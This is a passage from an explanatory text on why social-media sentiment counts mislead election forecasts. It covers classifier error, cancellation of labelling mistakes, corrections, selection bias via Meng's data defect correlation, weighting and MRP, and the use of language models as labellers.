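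Testing on people who are easy to classify raises the score much more than testing on easy tweets. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that studies which could tell Democrats from Republicans with 90% accuracy or more had tested on politicians and people who advertised their party. They built three groups of American users: governors, senators and representatives; people whose profiles declared their politics; and people whose profiles did not. For the third group, they started with 10,000 users, collected up to ten political tweets from each, and paid workers to judge which party the person favoured. They kept a user only if at least three of five workers agreed. To avoid selecting strong partisans, they chose tweets with hashtags that both parties used about equally.

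They then ran the same method, with ten-fold cross-validation, on each group. The last column of the table is calculated from each party's share.

| Group | Users | Accuracy | Always naming the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Users who declare their politics | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who mention politics | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The classifier was 40 points better than always naming the larger party for politicians, but only 8 points better for ordinary users. Cohen and Ruths's explanation is that politicians within each party repeat the same slogans and hashtags, while ordinary Democrats and Republicans write about much the same things. The politicians' most common hashtag, #obama, ranked 568th among ordinary users. When Cohen and Ruths trained a classifier on one group and tested it on another, its accuracy was only 54% to 72%.

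Even the 68% accuracy applies only to people whose politics others could work out. They made up about 3% of the original 10,000, and most of the rest had written too little about politics for anyone to label them. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023), a review and extension of this research, confirms that nearly all earlier methods had been tested on people who discuss politics. It also reports a higher accuracy, 78%, on a harder test of about 42,000 users whose official party registration was known. Prediction is therefore possible for ordinary users, but its accuracy is still well below 90%.

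Newer methods have the same problem. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, collected 12 datasets of news articles, tweets, party platforms and podcast descriptions with left or right labels. They found that existing neural classifiers did poorly on kinds of text they had not trained on. They also warn that public datasets often share texts, so a test on a supposedly new dataset can include texts from the training data.

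Tunggawan and Soelistio's tweets all carried #Election2016, so the people who wrote them were probably more like Cohen and Ruths's politically active users than like ordinary users. The 95.8% test score was therefore measured on tweets that other people found clear, written by people who were already talking about the election.

### Uneven labels and the missing positive tweets

Uneven labels flatter the classifier for John Kasich even more than the one for Sanders. The paper gives Kasich's an accuracy of 88% and an F1 for negative tweets of 0.578. Writing *e* for the share of mistakes, which is 0.12, the F1 formula gives the share of tweets that the classifier correctly labelled negative:

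2 × correct negatives = F1 × e / (1 − F1) = 0.578 × 0.12 / 0.422 = 0.164

The classifier therefore correctly labeled about 8% of his tweets as negative. Between 8% and 20% of his tweets were actually negative, depending on how many of the classifier's mistakes were on negative tweets. Always answering "positive" would have been right 80% to 92% of the time, so the classifier may have been no better than that.

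Uneven labels may also explain why the classifiers found no positive tweets about Clinton and Trump in the forecast week. For each of the six candidates with at least 1,000 training tweets, the table shows the approximate share that were positive, calculated from the published scores in the same way.

| Candidate | Positive share of training tweets | Positive tweets in the forecast week |
|---|---|---|
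| Clinton | 40% | 0 |
| Trump | 45% | 0 |
| Rubio | 52% | 1,239 |
| Cruz | 66% | 1,432 |
| Paul | 91% | 645 |
| Sanders | 90% | 3,335 |

Among the new tweets, the two candidates with mostly negative training tweets had no positive tweets, and the four with mostly positive training tweets had hundreds or thousands. A Naive Bayes classifier would produce this pattern if it got no useful information from the words. Its score for each label would then be just P(label), the label's share of the training tweets, so it would give every tweet the more common label. This could happen if, for example, the program prepared the new tweets differently from the training tweets, so that the words no longer matched.

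Among the minor candidates, Carson and Christie fit the pattern. Their training tweets were mostly negative, and the classifiers found no positive tweets about them in the forecast week. Carly Fiorina does not fit, since most of her 83 training tweets seem to have been negative and the classifier still found 88 positive ones. The scores for these candidates are based on too few tweets to be strong evidence either way. The test on later tweets also fits the pattern. The fifteen classifiers were right 65.75% of the time on average, while always giving the more common label would have been right about 69% of the time on average for the six candidates in the table, if the mix of labels stayed the same.

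If this is what happened, the forecast in effect counted all new tweets about each candidate whose earlier tweets had been mostly positive, and gave every other candidate zero. More of the labelled tweets were about Trump than about any other candidate. If a few more in every hundred of those had been positive, his classifier would have labelled all the new tweets about him positive, and he would probably have come first among the Republicans. The forecast would then have named the right Republican nominee, even though the classifier was no better at classifying tweets.

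Tunggawan and Soelistio could have checked this by comparing the classifiers' labels for the forecast week with the ones their annotators gave.

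## Do labelling errors cancel out in the total?

Many forecasters accept mislabelled posts because they only need the total. In 2010, O'Connor and colleagues justified this by comparing their word list to a noisy measuring instrument, whose errors they expected to cancel out over a large number of tweets. If they do, even a classifier that is right 66% of the time would work, given enough posts.

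Labelling errors cancel out when a classifier mistakes about as many pro-Clinton posts for pro-Trump ones as the reverse. Collecting more posts does not balance the errors. O'Connor and colleagues conceded in a footnote that errors would be a problem if they were related to opinion, for instance if some groups wrote in dialects that were harder to analyse. Gayo-Avello looked for proof that any of the early methods could tolerate noise and found none. Each method had one favourable report, and later attempts to repeat the results failed.

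### From accuracy to the total

The effect of errors on the total depends on two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of posts favouring Clinton that the classifier labels "for Clinton". Specificity is the share of posts favouring Trump that it labels "for Trump". Then:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the Clinton posts the classifier labelled correctly, and the second is the Trump posts it wrongly counted as hers. In the invented mayoral race, sensitivity for Marsh was 112/120, or 0.933, and specificity was 74/80, or 0.925. With a true share of 60%, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.933 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.59, matching the researcher's 59%.

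The number of posts does not appear in the formula, so collecting more posts does not remove the error caused by mislabelling. It does reduce random sampling error, so the measured share varies less, but that share may still be wrong.

Suppose 510 of 1,000 posts favour Clinton and 490 favour Trump, and a classifier is 95.8% accurate, like the average of Tunggawan and Soelistio's in cross-validation. It makes 42 mistakes. The total depends on which way they go:

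| Clinton posts labelled "for Trump" | Trump posts labelled "for Clinton" | Measured Clinton share |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 46.8% |
| 27 | 15 | 49.8% |
| 21 | 21 | 51.0% |
| 0 | 42 | 55.2% |

In the first row, sensitivity is 468/510, or 0.918, and specificity is 1. Clinton's share falls by 4.2 points and Trump wins. Even a split of 27 errors against Clinton and 15 against Trump is enough to change the winner. A classifier that made 100 mistakes, 50 each way, would be only 90% accurate but would get the total exactly right.

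A shift of 4.2 points in one candidate's share changes the lead by 8.4 points, because the other candidate gains what the first one loses. That is four times Clinton's lead in the 2016 national vote. One uncancelled mistake per thousand posts would change the lead by 0.2 points, nearly as much as Trump's 0.22-point lead in Michigan.

Errors sometimes cancel, but by luck. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used a small language model called Zephyr to look for hate speech in 500 tweets, 43.0% of which were hateful. Zephyr also labelled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, the formula gives a measured share of 51% when the true share is 60%, and 33% when the true share is 20%. So a researcher who checked Zephyr's total on one collection of tweets and then used Zephyr on another could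 get a total that is far off without knowing it.

The argument that errors cancel works better for following a trend. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the measured share rises and falls with the true share, and fitting the results to polls corrects for the constant part of the error. O'Connor and colleagues did something close to this, but their results depended heavily on the keyword. Tweets containing "jobs" gave a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's survey, but with the same word list, tweets containing "job" gave 0.10 and tweets containing "economy" gave 0.07.

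### A check against declared votes

Researchers usually test labels against the judgement of annotators, who are themselves guessing what a writer thinks. *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll* (Gayo-Avello, 2011) had a better check for the 2008 race, because some users had reported their own votes. The paper used four methods to infer how 20,000 people would vote from their 250,000 tweets. On election day, the website TwitVote asked people to tweet their vote with a particular hashtag. About 2,000 of the 20,000 did so, and 86.6% of them reported voting for Obama.

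The last row of the table shows a guesser who knows only that percentage and assigns each user to Obama at random with probability 0.866.

| Method | Precision, Obama | Precision, McCain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate the user mentions most | 82.4% | 7.8% | 50.7% |
| Word list | 88.8% | 17.7% | 61.9% |
| Word list with rules for negation | 92.7% | 10.7% | 50.6% |
| Phrases typical of declared supporters | 92.3% | 15.6% | 36.7% |
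| Informed guessing | 86.6% | 13.4% | 76.8% |

Counting mentions did worse than informed guessing on all three scores. The word list, which O'Connor and colleagues had also used, did best overall, but more than four in five of the people it labelled as McCain voters had voted for Obama. All four methods were less accurate than informed guessing, and always answering "Obama" would have been right 86.6% of the time.

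If the word list gave every user a label, the published scores also imply that it labelled about 62% of these users as Obama voters, 25 points too few. Out of every 100 users, it mislabelled about 31 Obama voters as McCain voters and about 7 McCain voters as Obama voters. It therefore labelled about 64% of Obama voters correctly (its sensitivity) and about 50% of McCain voters correctly (its specificity), which is no better than a coin toss for McCain voters.

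### Correcting the total

If a researcher knows the error rates, she can turn the formula round and solve for the true share. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Marsh, the correction gives (0.59 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.925 − 1), or 0.60, which is the true share of posts. But the researcher estimated both error rates from only 200 test posts. That alone leaves a margin of error of about four points either way in the corrected figure, even though she had 49,000 other posts. To reduce the margin to half a point, she would have to label around 13,000 posts by hand.

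The correction breaks down when the classifier is barely better than chance, because the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero. For Gayo-Avello's word list it is about 0.14. He inferred that 66.2% of his Florida users would vote for Obama, and the corrected figure is 118%. The correction also fails if the error rates change between the test posts and the new ones, as they evidently did for Tunggawan and Soelistio.

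Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, pointed out that most automated methods aim to classify single documents, while social scientists usually want the proportion in each category. Their method estimates the proportions directly from how often words appear, without classifying each document.

Suppose 1% of the hand-labelled Marsh posts mention potholes and 10% of the Doyle posts do, and that 4.6% of all the new posts mention them. Then:

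0.046 = Marsh's share × 0.01 + (1 − Marsh's share) × 0.10

The solution is 60%. The real method uses many combinations of words and finds the proportions that fit them best. It has a big advantage over a classifier that learns how common each label is, because the hand-labelled posts need not contain the candidates' supporters in the right proportions. But each candidate's supporters must write the same way in the hand-labelled posts and the new ones. If Marsh announces a road repair plan and 3% of new Marsh posts now mention potholes, the figure for all new posts rises to 5.8%. The same equation then gives Marsh 47%, even though nobody has changed sides.

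In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) acknowledge that direct estimation does worse when the meaning of language changes after the labelling, or when texts in different categories use language that is too similar. Their improved version did substantially better across 73 datasets. They also confirm that estimates from counting a classifier's labels can become more biased as its accuracy rises, as in the example with 42 and 100 mistakes.

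*Every tweet counts?* (Ceron, Curini and colleagues, 2012) applied Hopkins and King's method to politics in Italy and France. For seven Italian party leaders in 2011, it compared the share of positive tweets with survey ratings. The survey ratings were 5.7 points higher on average, and the gap varied from leader to leader. The correlation between the two measures over time was 0.93 for Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister, but close to zero for four of the seven leaders. There were only five to seven surveys per leader, so none of these correlations is very reliable.

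The French results were better. From 244,000 tweets, Ceron and colleagues estimated that François Hollande would beat Nicolas Sarkozy in the 2012 presidential run-off with 54.9%, and he won with 51.6%. The last published polls had given him between 52% and 53.5%. In the first round of the legislative election a month later, the Twitter estimates had a mean absolute error of 2.38 points, compared with an average of 1.23 for the polls. Ceron and colleagues overestimated the far left and underestimated the National Front, and suspected that far-right voters were rarer online or more reluctant to state their choice there.

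They also tested whether more tweets help, using 46 districts around 13 French cities. On average, each extra 1,000 tweets cut the error by about a quarter of a point. But by their figures, extra tweets made the forecast worse where more than about 48% of voters stayed at home, probably because the tweets came from people who did not go on to vote. Ceron, Curini and Iacus (2015), in *Using sentiment analysis to monitor electoral campaigns*, used the same method on the 2012 US presidential race and on Italian primaries, and again judged it a success.

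### Is a positive post a vote?

Even a corrected total counts posts that sound favourable but may not be, for example because they are sarcastic. Gayo-Avello describes a study by Mejova and colleagues of tweets about the 2012 Republican primaries. It found that the tweets were mostly negative, that they contained a huge amount of humour and sarcasm, and that their sentiment had little to do with the polls.

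Much political writing is also about the candidate the writer opposes. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used a language model to label 17.7 million German tweets on trending topics from 2021 to 2023 in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*. They estimate that 33% portrayed someone as an enemy or insulted them, and that another 21% criticised someone without doing either. Trending topics are more hostile than ordinary Twitter, but a count of positive tweets would still miss much of what people say about politics.

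Counting attacks as votes for the other side does not solve the problem. In a race with twelve Republicans, someone who attacks Trump could favour any of the other eleven. Even with two candidates, some voters dislike both. Trump's and Clinton's unfavourable ratings in the Quinnipiac poll add up to 115%, so at least 15% of voters viewed both unfavourably. People also criticise their own side. By Pournaki and Olbrich's count, left-leaning accounts criticised the Social Democrats about 36,000 times and the Greens 32,000 times, more than twice as often as they criticised the conservative politician Friedrich Merz.

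A candidate can get more attention without gaining support. O'Connor and colleagues found that the number of tweets mentioning Obama in 2008 followed his standing in the polls, with a correlation of 0.79. But the number mentioning McCain also followed Obama's standing, with a correlation of 0.74. The researchers suggest that both names were a sign of election news, most of which was good for Obama. A forecaster who treated mentions of McCain as support for him would have concluded that he was gaining when he was losing ground.

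### Language models as labellers

Large language models might handle sarcasm and context better than a word list. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on using these models to label social science texts. Of those papers, 85 recommended the practice, but more than half of the 85 did not address how to validate the labels.

Baumann and colleagues had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published studies and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further right than another's. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models tested, and about half were wrong with small models. Rewording the instructions made little difference on average, but by trying different models and wordings, a researcher could find an effect in 94% of the cases where none existed. Using 100 labels by people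 prevented such false findings better than using 100,000 by a model. These tests compared groups and did not estimate vote shares, but the same kind of labelling error affects both.

Kotte's results are closer to a forecast. In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% were against it. Labels from three open models gave estimates of 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9%, because the models labelled many of the opposing tweets as neutral. Kotte tried four versions of the instructions, including one that stressed safety and one that asked for reasoning first, and the estimates ranged from 25% to 54%. These were small models, well behind the best now available, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how newer models would do. But all three erred in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would not have cancelled the errors.

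Pournaki and Olbrich used such a model more carefully by subtracting its average error from its total. To estimate that error, they labelled 1,000 randomly chosen tweets themselves, disagreeing at first on 256 of them, and compared their agreed labels with the model's. The table gives the share of tweets that portrayed someone as an enemy or insulted them.

| Accounts | Model's share | Corrected share |
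|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| Right-leaning | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| No clear leaning | 26.8% | 18.9% |
| All | 34.2% | 32.7% |

The overall error was only 1.5 points, but the model's figure was too low for right-leaning accounts and much too high for accounts with no clear leaning. An election forecaster would care most about errors that differ by political camp. The corrected overall share is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way. If Pournaki and Olbrich had treated the model's labels as correct, they would have calculated a margin of error of 0.02 points from the 17.7 million tweets, about a hundred times too small.

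A better model would narrow that margin and make fewer mistakes about sarcasm, but the people who post would still differ from the people who vote. Gayo-Avello's TwitVote users had stated their votes, so they needed no labelling. In the seven states he studied, Obama's share among them was 35 points too high on average, and in North Carolina it was 98% against a real figure of 50%. The votes he inferred with the poor word list were only 13 points off, because its errors favoured McCain and offset part of the difference between Twitter users and voters.

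## Who is missing from a sample of posts?

The TwitVote users' heavy preference for Obama is an example of selection bias, which occurs when being in a sample is related to how people vote. Posts go through several such selections before a researcher counts them.

### From voters to posts

Most voters do not use the platform at all. About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016. As X, it still had 21% in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), and 18% when Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 adults in the first half of 2026. Pew changed its survey methods in 2023 and 2024, so the small decline may not mean much. The gaps between groups in the 2026 survey are larger:

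| Group of US adults | Share who use X |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 20% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 17% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% |
| Men | 23% |
| Women | 14% |
| College graduates | 22% |
| High school or less | 14% |
| Urban | 21% |
| Rural | 14% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 20% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 19% |

Republicans and Democrats are now about equally likely to use X, but its users aren't a fair sample of either party. In both parties, young men are far more likely than retired women to use X, and the two groups may want different candidates. Other platforms lean openly to one side. Truth Social, which belongs to Trump's media company, reaches 7% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats. Cerina and Duch note in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that people's politics often directly affect which platforms they join.

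Many users never post about the election. In *PoSSUM*, a paper on a system for polling X users, Cerina (2025) points out that people who discuss politics there follow it closely and are much more likely to vote than other people. Silent users are also hard to distinguish from people without accounts. McCain's supporters clearly tweeted less than Obama's in 2008, but Gayo-Avello could not tell whether fewer of them used Twitter or they were reluctant to state their views.

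A small number of accounts also write a large share of the posts. This matters most when one side posts more than the other, as in 2016, when Trump's supporters tweeted more often than Clinton's. Counting each person once, as Tunggawan recommended, removes this problem but still leaves out people who never post.

The researcher's search can skew the sample further. Cerina warns against searching for each candidate separately. If our researcher downloads 1,000 posts about Marsh, 1,000 about Doyle and 1,000 about a fringe candidate with 2% support, a third of her sample is about the fringe candidate. Gayo-Avello's 2008 collection had a milder form of this problem. It included at most 100 tweets per party's ticket, per county, per day, so the two tickets had equal counts wherever both drew more than 100. Searches can also leave out voters who post in other languages. Choy, Cheong and colleagues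 (2012), in *US Presidential Election 2012 Prediction using Census Corrected Twitter Model*, collected 7.5 million tweets, all in English, because they could not translate Spanish ones. They did this even though they believed Obama had particular influence among Hispanic voters.

Some accounts belong to news outlets, campaign groups, parody writers or people in other countries rather than to voters. Others are bots, programs that post automatically. Profile locations can identify foreign users, but only about half of the profiles in Gayo-Avello's data gave a usable location.

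In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) used detection software to estimate how many bots were tweeting about the election. They studied 20 million election tweets from 16 September to 21 October 2016. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the research took place, they classified 400,000 of the 2.8 million accounts (nearly 15%) as bots and attributed 3.8 million of the tweets (19%) to them. That is an average of 9.5 tweets per bot and about 6.8 for each of the other accounts. These figures are estimates because the software cannot identify bots with certainty, a difficulty Ferrara discusses in a later overview.

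Bots can bias a forecast when they support the candidates in different proportions from voters. With 19% of tweets coming from bots, a candidate favoured by half of people's tweets and 75% of bots' tweets would get 0.81 × 50 + 0.19 × 75, or about 54.8% of all tweets, so a forecaster would see a comfortable lead in a tied race.

Small differences at each stage can also multiply into a large one. In the mayoral race, Marsh got 47% of the vote but 60% of the posts. Suppose Marsh's supporters were 19% more likely than Doyle's to use the platform, those on the platform were 19% more likely to post about the race, and those who posted were 19% more likely to use a candidate's surname. A Marsh supporter would then be 1.19 × 1.19 × 1.19, or 1.69, times as likely as a Doyle supporter to end up in the sample, which is enough to turn 47% of the vote into 60% of the posts.

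### Measuring the damage

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives a formula for the error that selection causes. Suppose 100,000 people voted for mayor, 47,000 of them for Marsh, and 10,000 of the voters wrote the posts. Even if our researcher counts each writer once and labels everyone correctly, she finds 6,000 for Marsh, or 60%, which is 13 points above Marsh's actual share of 47%.

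So 6% of all voters both posted and supported Marsh. If posting had nothing to do with preference, the figure would be 10% of 47%, or 4.7%. The difference of 1.3 points is the covariance between posting and supporting Marsh. Dividing it by the 10% of voters who posted gives the error of 13 points. A covariance is also a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and substituting this gives Meng's formula:

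error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation

N is the number of people in the population and n the number in the sample. The standard deviation measures how divided the population is. If a share *p* of voters supports a candidate, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 in a tied race. The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and holding the opinion. For the mayoral race:

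0.087 × √(90,000 / 10,000) × 0.499 = 0.13

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of the error. It assumes that the recorded opinions are correct, so labelling mistakes are a separate source of error.

Meng also converts a biased sample into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would typically be as wrong:

effective sample size ≈ (n / (N − n)) / (data defect correlation)²

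By this measure, the 10,000 people who posted about the mayoral race give about as accurate an estimate as 15 voters picked at random. The TwitVote users did even worse, with errors in the seven states about as large as one would expect from asking two random voters in each state.

Researchers can calculate a sample's data defect correlation only after they learn the true result, because the sample has no data on the people outside it.

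### 2.3 million answers worth 400

To apply the formula to 2016, Meng guessed that all the polls in the last weeks before the election together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He calculated the correlation by comparing each state's results with estimates from a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. He used only respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, and left out the survey's weights to measure the bias in the raw answers.

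For Clinton the correlations were centred near zero. For Trump nearly all were negative, and they averaged about −0.005. Putting this into the formula for a sample of 1%, in a race close to a tie, gives:

−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025

In a sample of 2.3 million answers, Trump's share comes out 2.5 points too low if about 0.95% of his supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. That is a difference of one person in a thousand, but it reduces the effective sample size to about 400. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of 5 points. Anyone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would claim a margin of less than a tenth of a point.

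The 1% is a rough guess, and real pollsters weight their data, so 2.5 points does not measure how wrong the published polls were. The survey also counted undecided people as not supporting Trump, so some of the shortfall may come from people who decided late. But the calculation shows that a small bias can mislead a forecaster, since Clinton won the popular vote by only 2.1 points.

### More data and more confidence

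Collecting more posts reduces the error only if it also adds people who were missing. Suppose a race is tied, and Trump's supporters remain about a tenth less likely than others to be in the sample, however long the researcher collects posts. The table shows the results she would report.

| People in the sample | Trump's share | Claimed margin of error | True 50% within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
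| 400 | 47.5% | ±5 points | Yes |
| 1,000 | 47.5% | ±3.2 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | ±1 point | No |
| 100,000 | 47.5% | ±0.3 points | No |
| 2.3 million | 47.5% | ±0.07 points | No |

These are expected shares, and a small sample would vary around them. As with labelling errors, a larger sample reduces only the random error, which is all that the usual margin of error covers. A small sample at least has a wide margin of error, so readers can see that the estimate might be wrong. Meng calls the false confidence that comes with large samples the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

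The paradox appeared in the 2016 survey. The larger a state's turnout, the further Trump's result tended to fall outside the survey's margin of error for that state. His result was inside the margin only in Washington, D.C., Hawaii and Vermont, and barely so. Meng explains this with the formula, in which the ratio of the survey's error to a random sample's error grows with the square root of the population for a given correlation. With a correlation of 0.005, the error could be about 18 times the standard error of a random sample in California, where 14 million people voted, and about 6 times in Oklahoma, where 1.4 million did.

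Even reaching every user would not make the estimate accurate. Suppose 18% of voters were on X and all of them truthfully stated their choice. If the correlation between being on X and supporting a candidate were 0.05, the estimate of that candidate's support would still be off by 5.3 percentage points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of 88 people.

The best-known example is from 1936, long before social media. The American magazine *Literary Digest* polled its own readers, people in telephone directories and registered car owners about the presidential race. It received about 2.3 million answers and predicted that the Republican Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by a landslide. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote.

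People usually blame the failure of the Literary Digest's 1936 poll on its mailing lists, which favoured those who could afford a telephone or a car. But the magazine could also count only the people who mailed a ballot back, and supporters of one candidate may have been keener to do so. Gayo-Avello hints that the usual explanation is incomplete and refers readers to a 1988 study of the poll by Peverill Squire. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) largely credit the failure with persuading pollsters to adopt representative sampling.

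### The same survey in 2024

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated Meng's analysis for the 2024 election, in which Trump beat Kamala Harris. The survey, now called the Cooperative Election Study, interviewed 60,000 American adults. Its organisers draw a random adult from census data, then find the most similar person on a large online panel. They match people on traits such as sex and race, so the finished sample resembles the adult population in those traits.

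Trump's supporters were still missing. Among respondents who had probably or certainly voted, the data defect correlation for Trump averaged −0.0030 across the states, compared with −0.0045 in 2016 before rounding. For Harris it was +0.0013, so the survey exaggerated her support as well. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote was 13 points for all respondents, and 12 for confirmed voters. Chooi also calculated effective sample sizes, using all respondents:

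| State | Respondents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| California | 4,035 | 13 |
| Texas | 4,222 | 19 |
| Pennsylvania | 2,503 | 18 |
| Wyoming | 88 | 17 |
| Vermont | 85 | 12 |

Before weighting, the answers of the 4,222 Texans provided hardly more information than those of the 88 people from Wyoming. The survey's final weights remove most of the bias, but they use the actual election result, which forecasters don't have in advance.

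Chooi then tried a correction that a forecaster could have made. It puts the average correlation from 2016 into the formula to predict the error in the 2024 estimates, then subtracts that error. The typical error for Trump fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi made the correction after the election, but used only earlier data. It worked because the bias was similar in both years, and Chooi warns that the bias could change, especially if the survey changes its methods. This would be a bigger problem for a forecaster using posts, because platforms gain and lose users between elections and each study uses its own keywords.

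The bias in posts also seems to depend on the subject. Gayo-Avello describes a 2013 Pew study in which Mitchell and Hitlin compared reactions on Twitter with opinion polls on several political topics. Reactions on Twitter were sometimes more liberal than the public's and sometimes more conservative, which Mitchell and Hitlin attributed to different groups of users responding to different topics. A correction learned from one topic could therefore make the estimate for another worse.

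### Can weighting repair the sample?

Pollsters also use biased samples, because most people they contact don't respond. They deal with this by weighting, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily.

Suppose half the voters in the mayoral race are under 45, but 80% of the people who posted are. Marsh has the support of 65% of the younger posters and 40% of the older ones. The unweighted total is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40, or 60%. Weighting each age group as half the total gives 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 40, or 52.5%. This is closer to the real 47%, but Marsh is still ahead in the estimate. The remaining error arises because Marsh's supporters were more likely to post than Doyle's supporters of the same age.

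Weighting therefore removes the bias only if, within each group, being in the sample is unrelated to how people vote. More generally, Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) state in *Six Statistical Senses* that researchers can avoid selection bias when the chance that someone is missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded.

Gayo-Avello tested age weighting on the 2008 tweets. He found the ages of about 2,500 users by looking up their names and locations in online public records. Of these users, 23.7% were aged 18 to 29 and 54.5% were 30 to 44, compared with 18% and 29% of people who voted. People aged 45 and over made up about a fifth of the sample but more than half of voters. He then weighted each age group by its share of the turnout.

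| State | Error in Obama's share | Error after age weighting |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Florida | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Indiana | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Missouri | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| North Carolina | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| Ohio | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Texas | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Average | 13.10 | 11.61 |

Weighting by age took only 1.5 points off the average error, and the estimate for North Carolina got worse. The table uses turnout by age from the 2004 election, which a forecaster would have had. Using the real 2008 turnout gave an average error of 11.63 points, so a poor guess about who would vote was not the problem. Some of the remaining error comes from the word list that labelled the tweets, and weighting by age can't correct that.

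Gayo-Avello also considered whether city dwellers were overrepresented on Twitter, since densely populated counties were more Democratic in all seven states. Twitter users were more common in those counties in five states, but not in Missouri and Texas, which had the two largest prediction errors. An excess of city dwellers therefore cannot be the main explanation for the errors in those two states.

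In 2012, Choy and colleagues instead limited how many voters the tweets stood for. In one version of their model, the tweets represented everyone who used the internet, and past party support represented everyone else. In the other, the tweets represented only Twitter users. In Utah, where Obama won 25.5% of the vote, the first version's estimate was 48.8% and the second's was 36.0%, close to his 2008 share there of 35.5%. The second version did better than the first because it relied less on the tweets. Its average error across the states was 2.60 points, compared with 2.75 for repeating the 2008 result.

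Meng doubts that weighting can ever make a large biased sample as good as a random one of the same size. With nearly 140 million voters, the data defect correlation would have to fall to about 0.00008, and nobody knows people's chances of being in the sample precisely enough to achieve that. Weights that vary more from person to person also increase the middle term of the formula, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation by more than enough to offset that increase. Chooi adds that pollsters who weight the same raw data in different but reasonable ways can get very different forecasts.

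### Why the Xbox poll worked

Weighting can still work very well with the right information. In 2012 a team including David Rothschild and Sharad Goel ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console for the 45 days before the presidential election. Anyone on the platform could take part. The poll asked players which candidate they supported and for basic facts about themselves, as Goel explains in Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*. The players were mostly young men, so they were not representative of the electorate.

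The team adjusted the answers with a method called multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). It divides the electorate into many small groups, such as women aged 30 to 44 in Ohio who voted for Obama last time. A statistical model estimates each candidate's support in every group, and where a group has few respondents it relies more on similar groups. The last step is the same as in the mayoral example:

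estimate = sum over all groups of (group's share of voters × estimated support in the group)

Wang and colleagues found that the adjusted forecasts agreed with those of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of ordinary polls. Adjusting for past vote probably explains much of this agreement, since a young man who voted Republican last time and plays Xbox is likely to vote much like other young men who did. Gayo-Avello, by contrast, knew only his users' ages, and young people who tweet about politics may be quite unlike other young people.

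The Xbox team asked each respondent whom they supported, how old they were and how they had voted before. Tweets rarely include any of this. A researcher has to guess the writer's choice of candidate from the text, cannot check how the writer voted before, and often cannot check whether the writer is an American adult.

Trends in a poll can also mislead. In the Xbox poll, most of the apparent movement in support during the campaign came from changes in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to respond. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that it disappeared after they adjusted for party as well as demographics. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports the same pattern in several other surveys. After campaign events such as the first debate, the mix of respondents changed more than people's voting intentions.

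If one side's supporters tweet more after a good debate, their candidate will appear to rise in tweet counts even if nobody has changed their mind. This weakens the argument that a biased sample of tweets can still show whether a candidate is gaining. Pollsters can detect a change in who responds by checking how many of their respondents belong to each party, but a forecaster with only tweets would have to guess users' parties.

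### Asking a language model who is posting

Language models can now guess what social media users are like. Cerina and Duch acknowledge that simple totals from social media are usually severely biased, and propose using these guesses to adjust the results with MRP. Cerina's PoSSUM applied this approach to X during the 2024 presidential campaign.

PoSSUM finds people through two kinds of search, which get equal weight. One uses the names of all the candidates together. The other uses a random selection of topics trending in the United States, to reach people who pay less attention to politics. The system discards profiles with no stated location, then uses GPT-4o to infer whether each remaining account belongs to a real person and which state that person lives in.

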